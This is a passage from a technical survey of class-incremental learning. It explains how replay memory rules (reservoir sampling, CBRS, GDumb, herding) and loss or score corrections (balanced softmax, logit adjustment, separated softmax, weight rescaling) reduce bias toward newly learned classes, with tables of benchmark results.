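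The theorem also does not cover precision or recall. In experiments with several methods, Ma and Zhu compared old classes that had equal numbers of exemplars in the last step, and found that the classes learned earlier had higher precision and lower recall. Their explanation is that training has mostly pushed down the logit of a class without recent samples, so the network predicts that class only when the evidence is strong. The bias that correction methods look for between new and old classes therefore also exists among the old classes, where the log ratio of the counts is zero.

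### A loss based on the running score

Ma and Zhu built a loss that reduces the downward pressure on classes with low scores. With Q_k the running score of class k and Q_max the highest value it can approach, the loss for an image of class y is

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{z_y}}{e^{z_y}+\alpha\sum_{k\neq y} w_k\, e^{z_k}},\qquad w_k=\left(\frac{Q_k}{Q_{\max}}\right)^r$$

Ordinary cross-entropy is the case where αw_k equals 1 for every class. With the weighted loss, a class with a low score has a small w_k, so images of other classes barely lower its logit. The exponent r sets how strongly the loss protects such classes. The constant α makes the loss equal to cross-entropy when the classes are balanced and their samples arrive evenly mixed. For r = 1 and 100 classes, α is 199. The score uses the same weights, so when the loss reduces the downward pressure on a class, that pressure also lowers the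 class's score less.

The loss raised the final accuracy of all five methods tested on CIFAR-100 and on 100 ImageNet classes, with each dataset learned in ten steps and 20 exemplars stored per class. One of them, iCaRL, assigns an image to the class whose average exemplar features are nearest to the image's own. The other four enlarge the network as new classes arrive.

| Method | CIFAR-100, original loss | CIFAR-100, new loss | ImageNet-100, original loss | ImageNet-100, new loss |
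|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 45.4% | 47.4% | 24.4% | 32.8% |
| FOSTER | 49.3% | 52.8% | 20.9% | 23.4% |
| MEMO | 51.7% | 52.9% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| DER | 50.8% | 53.8% | 40.3% | 42.6% |
| TagFex | 56.0% | 57.9% | 41.7% | 43.0% |

With plain replay and 2,000 exemplars on CIFAR-100, final accuracy rose from 42.4% to 47.6% at the best settings. With too much protection (r = 5), accuracy fell to between 36.9% and 38.9%, below that of ordinary cross-entropy, because the network became worse at learning new classes. The loss added less than 1% to training time on average.

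These gains are weaker evidence for the effect of timing than they appear, because the loss also responds to the counts in the current step. At the best setting, a sample's influence on the score halves every 138 batches. In the last of ten CIFAR-100 steps, with 20 exemplars per class and batches of 128 images, 138 batches is fewer than three passes through the data. After a few more passes, earlier steps barely affect the score, which mainly reflects how common each class is in the current pool.

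In that situation, with r = 1, the loss multiplies the term for a new class by about 7.6 and the term for an old class by about 0.29. The ratio of these weights is 26 to 1, close to the imbalance ratio of 25 to 1, so for most of the step the method works much like a correction for unequal counts.

Ma and Zhu also applied the loss to methods that keep a pretrained network frozen, store no exemplars and leave old classes out of the training loss in later steps. In these methods, the step in which a class is learned can't cause bias. On a food data set with very unequal class sizes, the loss still raised L2P's accuracy on the rarer half of the classes from 29.3% to 40.9%, and this gain must come from correcting for unequal counts.

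Timing seems to play some part. In one test with plain replay, the new loss improved accuracy on the earlier classes but lowered it on the ten most recent old classes, although all the old classes had equal numbers of exemplars. A correction based only on current counts would have treated all the old classes alike. The new loss also helped methods that already adjust the last layer for the bias toward new classes. A direct test would compare the recall of old classes from different steps under the new loss and under a correction that uses only current counts.

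### What survives of the usual account

Unequal counts do bias the last layer, and this bias accounts for much of the difference between replay methods. A developer who knows how common each class is in use can remove a large part of it with a single correction value for the newest classes. Differences in when the old classes were learned add a similar bias among them, so a separate value for each step may work better.

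The claim that a small memory makes old classes a minority also holds, but the shortage that matters most is of distinct images. Balanced batches correct the class frequencies and prevent minority collapse, but they do not provide information about how the discarded images varied, which the last layer needs to place its boundary.

Correcting the scores restores recall only for old images that the network assigns to new classes because of a constant shift in the scores. It does not restore recall when the network confuses old classes with one another, when a boundary has the wrong slope, or when a class's exemplars represent it badly. A developer can find out which problem dominates by fitting an offset on a few withheld images and measuring each class's recall again. If an old class still has low recall, changing the offset further will not help it, and the fix has to come from its exemplars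 or from training.

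## Choosing which samples to keep and how often to replay them

A developer with a small memory has to decide separately which old samples to store and how often to show each of them in training. At step five of the CIFAR-100 example, the memory is balanced, with 25 images of each of the 80 old classes. But if the developer pools these images with the 10,000 new ones and draws batches at random, each new class still appears 20 times as often as each old one.

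Filling half of every batch from the memory cuts the ratio of new to old images per class to 4 to 1, because a batch of 128 then has 64 images spread over 80 old classes and 64 over 20 new ones. To reach 1 to 1, the training program has to pick a class uniformly at random, then an image from that class.

Batches can also be balanced when the memory is not. If the memory holds 900 wolf photos and 100 fox photos, choosing the two classes equally often shows the network as many foxes as wolves, and each fox photo appears nine times as often as each wolf photo. Repeating the samples of a small class like this is called oversampling. Undersampling balances the classes by leaving out samples of the large class.

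### Reservoir sampling

In a long stream of data, the developer may not know in advance how many samples or classes will arrive. Reservoir sampling fills a memory of m slots without that knowledge. Vitter, in *Random Sampling with a Reservoir* (1985), credits the simplest version to Alan Waterman:

1. Store the first m samples.
2. When sample number t arrives, with t greater than m, accept it with probability m/t.
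3. If the sample gets in, pick one stored sample at random and overwrite it.

After t samples, every sample seen so far has the same chance, m/t, of being in the memory. Suppose this holds for some t. The next sample enters the memory with probability m/(t + 1) and, if it does, replaces any particular stored sample with probability 1/m. A stored sample therefore survives with probability 1 − 1/(t + 1) = t/(t + 1). Its chance of being in the memory is now m/t × t/(t + 1) = m/(t + 1), so the claim also holds after t + 1 samples.

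Reservoir sampling gives every sample in the stream the same chance of being kept, so the memory has about the same class proportions as the stream. This works well when the stream is balanced. For example, after the five CIFAR-100 steps, a reservoir of 2,000 slots holds about 20 images per class.

Reservoir sampling gives every sample seen so far the same chance of being in the memory, which works badly for a rare class. Suppose the memory has 1,000 slots and a class supplied 200 of the first 10,000 samples. Each sample then has a one in ten chance of being stored, so the class has about 20 slots. If no more of its samples arrive, each one's chance after a million samples is one in a thousand, and the class has 0.2 slots on average. There is an 82% chance that none of its samples are stored, in which case changing how replay batches are drawn cannot help.

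### Class-balancing reservoir sampling

Chrysakis and Moens (2020), in *Online Continual Learning from Imbalanced Data*, changed the rule so that small classes keep their samples. Their method, class-balancing reservoir sampling (CBRS), labels a class "full" if it is the largest class in a memory with no empty slots, or ever has been. For each arriving sample, the algorithm does the following:

1. If the memory has an empty slot, store the sample.
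2. Otherwise, check whether the sample's class is full. If it isn't, pick a random sample of the largest class and overwrite it with the new one.
3. If the class is full, let m_c be the number of its samples in the memory and n_c the number seen in the stream so far. With probability m_c/n_c, overwrite a random stored sample of the same class. Otherwise, discard the new sample.

Line 2 moves slots from large classes to small ones. Line 3 is ordinary reservoir sampling within one class, so the stored samples remain a random selection of all the samples seen from that class.

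For example, suppose a memory of six slots holds four wolves and two foxes. Wolf is the largest class and therefore full. A third fox arrives and replaces a random wolf, which leaves three of each and makes fox full as well. A fourth fox is stored with probability 3/4, and it can only replace another fox. Then a bear arrives and replaces a wolf or a fox. A second bear replaces a sample from whichever class still has three, and the memory ends with two of each.

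If the whole stream contains C classes and the memory has m slots, the method guarantees that a class with fewer than m/C samples keeps all of them. Once all m slots are filled, at most C classes share them, so the largest class in memory has at least m/C samples. A class with fewer can never be the largest, so line 2 never removes its samples and the algorithm never labels it full. With 1,000 slots and ten classes, a class of 60 samples keeps all 60 however long the stream runs.

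Chrysakis and Moens tested CBRS on streams that present one class at a time and show each batch of ten images once, with five training updates per batch. To make the streams imbalanced, they randomly chose to keep 1%, 3.2%, 10%, 32% or 100% of each class's images. They used the standard test sets, and the network for the CIFAR data was pretrained on ImageNet. The memory held 500 samples for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (photos of clothing), and 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives the final accuracy, averaged over ten streams. Gradient-based selection, an earlier method, is designed to store samples whose gradients point in different directions.

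| Rule for filling the memory | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir sampling | 67.9% | 64.1% | 54.7% | 28.1% |
| Gradient-based selection | 74.2% | 64.9% | 63.3% | 23.0% |
| CBRS | 83.3% | 75.0% | 73.4% | 40.2% |

Class sizes and buffer size explain much of the gap on CIFAR-100. The stream has about 14,600 images, and the 20 smallest classes have five each. A reservoir of 1,000 slots keeps about 7% of the images, so it ends with none from roughly 20 of the 100 classes. CBRS keeps all five images from each of the 20 smallest classes and about 11 from every other class.

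The advantage of CBRS over reservoir sampling shrinks as the memory grows. On Fashion-MNIST, CBRS led by 12.8 points with 100 slots and by 1.9 with 5,000. It took about as much computing time as reservoir sampling, while gradient-based selection took roughly ten times as long.

### Replay weighted by inverse class size

CBRS can't always balance the memory. If the smallest of five classes has 51 samples, a perfectly balanced memory would hold only 255 samples and leave most of its 1,000 slots empty. Chrysakis and Moens therefore fill every slot and correct for the remaining imbalance when drawing samples for replay. A stored sample's chance of selection is inversely proportional to the number of stored samples in its class, so replay draws from every class equally often.

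They then tested each storage rule with this weighted replay and with uniform replay, in which every stored sample is equally likely to be replayed. All figures are accuracies.

| Memory | Rule | MNIST, uniform | MNIST, weighted | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-10, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Reservoir sampling | 71.3% | 76.3% | 54.2% | 56.7% |
| 1,000 | CBRS | 86.0% | 86.1% | 74.4% | 73.7% |
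| 5,000 | Reservoir sampling | 77.9% | 86.3% | 68.7% | 73.1% |
| 5,000 | CBRS | 85.6% | 90.3% | 76.8% | 78.3% |

With 1,000 memory slots, weighted replay added 2.5 points to reservoir sampling on CIFAR-10, while switching to CBRS added 20. Weighted replay can only repeat stored samples, and a 1,000-slot reservoir keeps about three of the 50 images in each of the smallest CIFAR-10 classes. With 5,000 slots it keeps about 17, and weighting helps more. On MNIST, weighted replay from the larger reservoir matched CBRS with uniform replay.

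Weighting made almost no difference to CBRS with 1,000 slots, because that memory is already close to balanced. In the CIFAR-10 stream, its largest class has only about twice as many images as its smallest. With 5,000 slots, the smallest classes don't have enough images to fill their share, so the ratio rises to about 18 to 1 and weighting becomes useful.

Even when all classes are replayed equally often on average, the gaps between replays can vary. *Beyond Class Marginals* (Dai, Roongjirarat and Ye, 2026) considers a balanced memory of 200 classes, with eight samples drawn per update, each from a different class. Each class is then replayed every 25 updates on average. But if the classes are drawn independently of earlier updates, some go much longer without replay, and the longest gap in 3,000 updates was 263 updates. During such a gap, training on images of other classes can keep lowering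 the missing class's logit.

Their remedy shuffles the list of stored classes, takes eight at a time, and reshuffles when the list runs out. With C classes and b samples per update, the gap between replays of a class is at most 2⌈C/b⌉ − 1 updates, which is 49 here. This happens when a class comes up in the first batch of one pass and the last batch of the next. In their main experiments, this schedule raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 points over independent balanced draws, but with pretrained networks it made no material difference once the replay batches were larger. The timing of replay seems to matter far less than whether the memory contains the class at all.

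### Repeated exemplars and memorisation

The main objection to oversampling is that the network memorises the exemplars. If a class with five images arrives halfway through the CIFAR-100 stream of Chrysakis and Moens, weighted replay shows those images about 500 times in total before the stream ends, or about 100 times each. The network can learn to recognise those five photos without getting better at recognising the class.

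Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021) found evidence of this on three benchmarks in *Rehearsal revealed*. Networks trained with replay tended to stay in a region where the loss on earlier steps is low, but they risked overfitting the memory, which harmed their accuracy on other images. Bonicelli, Boschini and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning* that repeated training on a small memory draws the decision boundaries tightly around the stored samples. They added a penalty that limits how sharply each layer's output can change around those samples, which improved several replay methods. This is the same problem as exemplars shrinking to nearly a single point in feature space, described in terms of the decision boundary.

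*A simple but strong baseline for online continual learning* (2022) reports that when each new batch arrives only once, extra updates help the network learn the stream but make it overfit the memory more. Replaying less can therefore reduce overfitting but also hurt learning. The paper's method, Repeated Augmented Rehearsal, combines the extra updates with random changes to the images each time they are used. The network then doesn't train on the identical picture 100 times, though it still sees only five different foxes.

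Another option is to fit more exemplars into the same space. The method in *Exemplar Masking for Multimodal Incremental Learning* (2024) stores only the parts of each image that mainly show the object. Old classes are still a minority, but the imbalance is smaller.

### Discarding new data to match the memory

Undersampling avoids repeating stored samples by cutting the new classes down to the size of the old ones. *GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania) takes this to the extreme. It fills a memory with equal numbers of samples per class and, when predictions are needed, trains a new network from scratch on that memory alone. The network therefore never trains on an unbalanced batch and has no earlier training to forget.

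The storage rule is simpler than CBRS. With k slots and c classes so far, it stores a sample only if the class is new or holds fewer than k/c slots, and it makes room by removing a random sample of the largest class. Once a class has its share, the rule discards all later samples of that class. The memory therefore favours early samples, which would be a drawback for the checkout camera if a product's packaging changed during the season.

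Prabhu and colleagues meant GDumb as a challenge to the field. On streams that show each sample once, it beat methods designed for such streams. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 stored images, GDumb reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 41.3% for plain replay and 47.6% for a method that replays the samples most disturbed by the latest update. With 200 stored images, the figures were 35.0%, 27.5% and 29.8%.

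GDumb fell far behind when the other methods could train on each step's data many times. On CIFAR-100 in 20 steps with 2,000 exemplars, its final accuracy was 24.1%, compared with 42.9% for iCaRL and 46.9% for BiC, the two-parameter bias correction of Wu and colleagues. With 20 images per class, GDumb discards 480 of the 500 images of each new class before training starts. The gap of about 20 points is a rough estimate of the accuracy lost by discarding them, although the methods differ in other ways too.

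The result reversed again when a first step of 50 classes was followed by 50 steps of one class each, with the memory growing from 1,000 to 2,000 images. GDumb averaged 58.4%, against 47.1% for BiC and 44.2% for iCaRL. Prabhu and colleagues suspect that methods such as bias correction deteriorate over many steps. GDumb trains a new network from scratch each time, so it doesn't accumulate this deterioration.

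*Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (2022) rejects GDumb as a continual learning method because it never adapts an existing network. That is fair, but it may not matter to a developer who can retrain on a small memory. GDumb's dependence on memory size is a more serious limit, because it learns only from stored samples and can only guess if storing them is not allowed.

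### Images with several labels, and unequal shares

Many photos contain several objects, which makes a balanced memory harder to define. A kitchen photo may show a person, a common class, and a toaster, a rare one, so deleting it to make room costs both classes a sample. Kim, Jeong and Kim (2020), in *Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning Reservoir Sampling*, designed a rule for this case. It sets a target share of the memory for each class i from the number of its samples seen so far, n_i:

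$$p_i = \frac{n_i^{\rho}}{\sum_j n_j^{\rho}}$$

The exponent ρ controls how closely the class proportions in memory match those in the stream. Suppose one class has supplied 100,000 samples and another 1,000, and the memory has 1,000 slots. With ρ = 1, the classes get 990 and 10 slots, as in reservoir sampling. With ρ = 0.5 they get 909 and 91, and with ρ = 0 they get 500 each. A negative exponent favours the rare class, which gets about 715 slots at ρ = −0.2.

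A new image's chance of being stored in memory depends almost entirely on its rarest label. If the target for each class is 30 images, and the stream has contained 5,000 people and 100 toasters, a kitchen photo with a person and a toaster is stored with a probability of about 30/100, compared with 30/5,000 for a photo of a person alone. To make room, the algorithm picks a class that exceeds its target, usually the one with the largest excess. Among that class's images, it considers those with the fewest labels from classes at or below their targets, and deletes the one whose removal brings the memory closest to the target shares. It would therefore delete a photo of a person without a toaster before one with both.

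Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 35,072 training photos covering 70 object classes, learned in four steps with 2,000 memory slots and a pretrained network. The test set had 100 images per class. Minority classes had fewer than 200 training images and majority classes had more than 900. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the classes in each group.

| Training | Majority | Moderate | Minority | All classes |
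|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir sampling | 67.0 | 47.8 | 14.5 | 47.5 |
| Partitioning reservoir sampling | 65.4 | 52.5 | 34.5 | 53.2 |
| All the data at once, one pass | 72.9 | 53.2 | 12.7 | 51.2 |

Under the new rule, the majority classes lost 1.6 points and the minority classes gained 20. The network in the bottom row saw every image once, in natural proportions, and did worse on the minority classes than either replay method, so having all the images doesn't by itself help those classes.

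Medical images raise the same difficulty because one scan shows several organs. *BBR-Net* (2026) scores each scan by summing 1/n_c over the structures it shows, where n_c is the number of scans that show structure c. A scan showing only an organ that appears in 1,000 scans scores 0.001, and if it also shows a structure that appears in ten scans, it scores 0.101. The method combines this score with a measure of how complex the outlines are, then replays high-scoring scans more often.

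Kim and colleagues found the best results with ρ near zero, and accuracy fell as the shares became less equal. Their test set had the same number of samples per class, which favours equal shares. *Online Continual Learning from Imbalanced Data with Kullback-Leibler-loss based replay buffer updates* uses a similar parameter, which varies the shares from the stream's proportions, through equal shares, to the inverse of the stream's proportions. The best setting on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 varied with the data set and the statistics of the stream.

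Chrysakis and Moens concede that giving every class an equal share of memory assumes all classes are equally hard and equally important, which is reasonable only when the developer knows nothing more. Old classes with equal numbers of exemplars can lose very different amounts of recall, so moving some memory slots from the orange class to the dog class may raise average recall. Classes can also differ in importance. In intrusion detection, for example, a missed attack may do far more harm than a false alarm.

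### Typical or varied exemplars

After deciding how many slots a class gets, the developer has to choose which samples fill them. The most common method is herding, which Rebuffi and colleagues used in iCaRL. It adds one exemplar at a time, each time choosing the sample that brings the average features of the chosen set closest to the class average.

Suppose a class has four images, described by a single feature with values 0, 1, 2 and 9, so the average is 3. Herding picks 2 first, then 1, then 9, because adding 9 brings the average of the three to 4, which is closer to 3 than the average of 1 that adding 0 would give. A rule that takes the images closest to the average would pick 2, 1 and 0 and miss the outlier.

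The selection method often has a limited effect on accuracy. In a five-step test, *EXACFS* (2024) found comparable accuracy with herding, random selection and selection of the samples closest to the average. On text classification, however, *ICARE* (2026) reports better accuracy with herding and with Rainbow, which selects varied samples, than with random selection. Forgetting was 12.04 with random selection and 8.12 with Rainbow, but Rainbow took about 450 seconds to choose its samples, nearly nine times as long as herding.

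Exemplars that were typical of a class when it was new may stop being typical as the features change. *Uniform Herding* (2026) reselects exemplars for every class after each step, using the current features. With 2,000 exemplars, it had higher final accuracy and less forgetting than iCaRL. The two methods also differ in their training loss and in what they store, so the improvement may not come from the reselection.

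Variety matters more when a class contains distinct groups, like the red and green apples. *D-CBRS* (2022) extends CBRS by clustering the stored samples of each class and removing samples from the largest cluster first. The experiments merged pairs of digits, such as 2 and 9, into single classes. On five merged classes, accuracy was 75.2% with CBRS and 79.7% with clustering. When the algorithm was given the original digit labels instead of having to infer the clusters, its accuracy was 84.6%, against 76.8% for CBRS. On ordinary MNIST classes, clustering didn't help (80.6%, against 82.8% for CBRS).

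*CARES* (Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues, 2026) gives each class an equal share of the memory and selects varied samples while avoiding outliers. A frozen pretrained network extracts features from each image. Within each class, the algorithm gives low weight to images that are very isolated or nearly duplicates of others, then picks a set so that every image in the class is close to a chosen one. On an imbalanced CIFAR-100 stream split into 20 steps, with only 100 stored samples and the step given at test time, accuracy was 54.9%, compared with 47.3% for the best competing method and 44.7% for uniform random selection.

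On the balanced version of the stream, the method beat random selection by only 2.6 points, so most of its ten-point lead under imbalance probably comes from the equal class shares. Its features come from a network trained elsewhere, so they help only if they separate the new classes' images.

Even carefully selected samples can take up a lot of storage. *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation* (2026) notes that methods with a fixed number of selected exemplars per class generally do much better than reservoir sampling, but usually need up to 100 per class to stay competitive. With 1,000 classes, that is up to 100,000 images.

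### Replaying what the network has started to miss

The rules so far are based on class size or on what the images look like. A developer can also test the network on old images and replay the ones it now gets wrong. Nae, Barbu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Learning on the Fly* with a small object detector for indoor drones. The detector learned one class per step, starting with three types of ground vehicle, then other drones, then people.

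After each step, their program recorded the recall on each old image, meaning the share of its objects that the detector found with a sufficiently overlapping box. Before the next step, it measured recall again and chose the images with the largest drop to replay. They compared this with replaying images chosen uniformly at random and with replaying the images with the lowest current recall. If recall falls from 100% to 50% on one photo and stays at 20% on another, the largest-drop rule chooses the first, which the detector once handled well, while the lowest-recall rule chooses the second, which may just be blurred.

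The table gives mean average precision, averaged over the classes from all five steps and over three runs. This metric is related to the area under the precision-recall curve but is stricter because it also requires accurate bounding boxes.

| Share of old images replayed | Uniform random | Lowest recall | Largest drop in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61.2% | 78.4% | 83.0% |
| 10% | 75.1% | 82.2% | 86.5% |
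| 25% | 85.1% | 85.6% | 87.9% |
| 50% | 88.7% | 87.3% | 87.9% |

At 5%, choosing by the drop in recall beat random replay by almost 22 points, but at 50% the choice no longer mattered. Its 4.6-point lead over the lowest-recall rule at 5% is uncertain, because there were only five classes and three runs, and each average varied by about four points between runs. The method also needs a pool of old images to score, 800 by default for a selection of 200, so it saves training time but not storage.

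### Replay rules for deepfake detectors

A detector of AI-generated images has only two classes, real and fake, but new image generators keep appearing. As they do, images from old generators become a minority of the fake training data. In *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025) compared several replay rules on images from 36 generators, introduced four at a time in order of release date. Each group added 16,000 fake and 16,000 real images.

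Class-balanced replay kept a fixed total of 10,000 or 20,000 images, divided equally among the generators. Harmonic replay kept all of a generator's images at first, then one half, one third, one quarter and so on as new groups arrived, with no fixed total. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for four pretrained networks separating real images from fakes by generators already seen. This area is the chance that the detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real image. The last column compares the average amount of training with the amount needed to train on all the data so far.

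| Training data | DINOv2 | ViT-L CLIP | ResNet-50 CLIP | EfficientNet-B0 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything so far | 99.3% | 98.2% | 92.0% | 95.4% | 100% |
| New images only | 96.2% | 93.7% | 82.1% | 91.8% | 23% |
| Class-balanced replay, 10,000 | 98.1% | 97.4% | 86.8% | 93.1% | 30% |
| Class-balanced replay, 20,000 | 98.6% | 97.7% | 87.5% | 93.4% | 36% |
| Harmonic replay | 98.7% | 98.0% | 89.6% | 93.3% | 43% |

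Replay recovered most of the loss in the two large networks, DINOv2 and ViT-L CLIP, and about half to three quarters of it in ResNet-50. Averaged over the four networks, harmonic replay came within 0.9 points of training on everything when tested on generators from the next group, which the detector had not yet seen.

Harmonic replay had the best average on three of the four networks, but the comparison doesn't show that its shares are better than equal ones. Judging from the reported figures, it replayed about 43,500 images by the last group, more than twice as many as the larger class-balanced memory held. A fair test would give both rules the same number of images.

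Pellegrini and colleagues also argue that fading out old generators is natural because people stop using them. That reasoning applies less well to a shop, where customers still buy the apples from season one, and it fails for classes that disappear from a stream and later return.

The area under the ROC curve, like the area under the precision-recall curve, depends only on how a detector ranks samples, so a detector could score 98% and still miss many fakes from old generators at the threshold its operators use.

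## Correcting the loss function or the output scores

After choosing which samples to store and how often to replay them, a developer can reduce the remaining bias toward new classes by correcting the loss during training or the last layer's scores after training. The developer can also replace the last layer with a different rule for choosing a class.

### Balanced softmax

Balanced softmax multiplies each class's term in the softmax by n_k, the number of training samples that class has in the current step:

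$$q_k(x) = \frac{n_k\,e^{z_k}}{\sum_j n_j\,e^{z_j}}$$

The loss for an image of class y is −log q_y. At test time, the network predicts the class with the highest logit, without adjusting for the class counts.

Multiplying the exponentiated logit of class k by the class count n_k is the same as adding log n_k to the logit. The formula then includes the log ratio of the counts, so the logits don't learn it, whereas they do with ordinary cross-entropy.

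Suppose the pool has 25 foxes and 500 wolves, and an image gets a logit of 4 for fox and 6 for wolf. Over these two classes, ordinary softmax gives fox a probability of 12%, and balanced softmax gives it 0.7%. With balanced softmax, the downward push on the fox logit shrinks from 0.12 to 0.007 if the image shows a wolf, and the upward push grows from 0.88 to 0.99 if it shows a fox.

*Balanced softmax cross-entropy for incremental learning with and without memory* (Jodelet, Liu and Murata, 2021) took this loss from work on long-tailed data and added it to a network trained with distillation. The network first learned 50 CIFAR-100 classes, then ten more in each of five later steps. The table gives average incremental accuracy.

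| Exemplars per class | Ordinary cross-entropy | Balanced softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.8% | 51.6% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 56.9% |
| 10 | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 20 | 43.8% | 62.2% |
| 50 | 53.0% | 64.4% |

The gain falls from 27 points with one exemplar to 11 points with 50. This is expected if the loss mainly removes the log ratio, which falls from 6.2 to 2.3 over the same range.

### Logit adjustment during training

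Huang and colleagues use nearly the same loss, with the class's share of the training data, π_k, in place of its count:

$$L(x,y) = -\log\frac{e^{z_y+\tau\log\pi_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k+\tau\log\pi_k}}$$

If τ is 1 and the shares come from the whole pool, this is balanced softmax, because dividing every count by the same total doesn't change the softmax output. Like balanced softmax, it keeps the class proportions out of the logits.

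Huang and colleagues instead calculate each class's share from the labels in a sliding window of recent batches, by default only the current one, so the method works without information about when an incremental step begins or ends. Taken literally, the formula drops any class that is missing from the window, so images of other classes don't lower its logit.

The loss was tested on CIFAR-100 in ten steps, with 2,000 exemplars and a single pass through the new images. Setting τ to 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. An infinite τ was approximated by removing from the sum every class rarer than the image's own class.

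| Setting | Final accuracy | Average forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 0 | 19.4% | 29.1 |
| τ = 1 | 27.0% | 10.7 |
| τ approaching infinity | 22.7% | 2.7 |

The extreme setting almost eliminated forgetting but gave lower accuracy than τ = 1. It apparently protected rare classes so strongly that the network learned too little about the new classes.

Surprisingly, class proportions computed from the actual contents of the stream and the memory gave only 22.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a network trained in a single pass responds more to the labels in each batch than to the class proportions over a whole step.

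### Separated softmax

Ahn and colleagues remove the competition between old and new classes from the loss. For an image of a new class, the softmax covers only the new classes, and for an exemplar it covers only the old ones:

$$L(x,y) = \begin{cases}-\log\dfrac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{k\in\text{new}}e^{z_k}} & \text{if } y \text{ is new}\\[2ex]-\log\dfrac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{k\in\text{old}}e^{z_k}} & \text{if } y \text{ is old}\end{cases}$$

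This prevents new images from lowering the old classes' logits through the classification loss, however many new images there are.

The weakness is that no term compares an old class with a new one. Adding 5 to every new-class logit would leave the loss unchanged but turn many correct fox predictions into wolf predictions. Huang and colleagues similarly object that fully separating the gradients of old and new classes keeps the network from building clear boundaries between them.

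The method still worked well in practice. On ImageNet, learned in ten steps with 10,000 stored exemplars, its average accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 56.4% for the two-parameter correction of Wu and colleagues. Each batch combined 128 new images with 32 exemplars. Using 16 or 64 exemplars per batch instead changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

*Essentials for Class Incremental Learning* (Mittal, Galesso and Brox, 2021) keeps the separate softmax for new images and adds an ordinary softmax over all classes to compare new classes with old ones. The added softmax is computed on a small set with equally many samples of every class. With distillation, average accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 52.7% to 60.9%.

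The new classes' weight vectors were still longer than the old classes', but the gap was smaller than before. Lowering the learning rate in the later steps removed most of the remaining gap and raised accuracy to 64.8%. Mittal and colleagues attribute that part of the bias to the change in data between steps, which the separate softmax does not address.

### Fine-tuning on a balanced subset

Balanced fine-tuning adds a few training passes after ordinary training, using a set with equal numbers of samples per class. At step five of the CIFAR-100 example, that set has 25 images of each of the 100 classes. The network has already learned from all 500 images of each new class, so this method loses less information than undersampling from the start.

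Jodelet and colleagues compared this with other corrections on their network, with 20 exemplars per class.

| Correction | Average incremental accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 43.8% |
| Equal numbers of old and new images per batch | 49.8% |
| Equal chance for every class in each batch | 56.0% |
| Loss weighted by inverse class size | 57.0% |
| Balanced fine-tuning | 59.5% |
| Separated softmax with oversampling | 61.2% |
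| Balanced softmax | 62.2% |

The last three results are within three points of one another, and the best is from the method the paper promotes, so the table is weak evidence for ranking them. All three do beat oversampling alone in the table.

Fine-tuning also delays when the network can be used. LUCIR normalises the last layer and penalises changes in the features. In ten steps on ImageNet, its final accuracy was 48.3% with balanced fine-tuning and 40.4% without it. Replacing the fine-tuning with balanced softmax gave 51.4%, and the network could make predictions at any point during training.

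### Rescaling the last-layer weights

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning*, correct the scores using only the trained weights. They divide the average length of the old classes' weight vectors by the average length of the new ones, and multiply every new-class logit by the result:

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{mean}_{k\in\text{old}}\lVert w_k\rVert}{\text{mean}_{k\in\text{new}}\lVert w_k\rVert}$$

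If the old vectors have an average length of 1 and the new ones an average length of 2, γ is 0.5. All new classes share this factor, so their ranking relative to one another stays the same.

On CIFAR-100 in five steps with 2,000 exemplars, this raised the final accuracy of a network trained with distillation from 42.9% to 59.2%. Forcing all weight vectors to have the same length during training raised it to only 46.0%. Zhao and colleagues argue that a constrained last layer pushes the bias into the features, where it is harder to correct.

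The method relies on longer weight vectors producing higher logits. When the features are positive, however, large negative weights lengthen a vector but lower its logit. Zhao and colleagues therefore also tried keeping the weights positive during training, which improved the results. But some training procedures produce weight lengths that don't reflect class frequency, as Menon and colleagues found for Adam.

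### The two-parameter correction

Wu and colleagues fit the correction to data instead. They leave the old logits unchanged and replace each new-class logit by

$$q_k = \alpha z_k + \beta$$

Weight rescaling is the special case with α = γ and β = 0. All new classes share the same α and β.

Before training, the developer sets aside a small part of the exemplars and an equal number of images per new class, then trains the network on the rest. The developer then freezes the network and chooses the α and β that minimise ordinary cross-entropy on the held-out images. Held-out images are necessary because the network fits its training exemplars too closely for them to show how it scores other images of the old classes.

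Each exemplar held out is one fewer to train on. At step five of the CIFAR-100 example, holding out a tenth gives two or three images per class, about 250 in total, to fit the two numbers. Final accuracy was 56.7% with a tenth held out and 51.2% with four tenths, so Wu and colleagues used a tenth on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On their face data they held out a fifth, so that every person had at least one held-out photo.

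The 2019 results were strongest on the large data sets. The ImageNet figures are top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the five highest-scoring classes. EEIL combines distillation with balanced fine-tuning, and Learning without Forgetting stores no exemplars. Wu and colleagues read the figures for the three older methods off published graphs.

| ImageNet classes learned | Two-parameter correction | EEIL | iCaRL | Learning without Forgetting |
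|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94.1% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 200 | 92.5% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 77.0% |
| 500 | 85.7% | 71.0% | 63.0% | 52.5% |
| 1,000 | 73.2% | 52.0% | 44.0% | 39.0% |

On faces, the correction reached 95.9% after 1,000 people, against 94.3% for iCaRL. After 10,000 people, it reached 88.0%, against 65.6% for iCaRL. But on CIFAR-100, it did about as well as iCaRL and EEIL.

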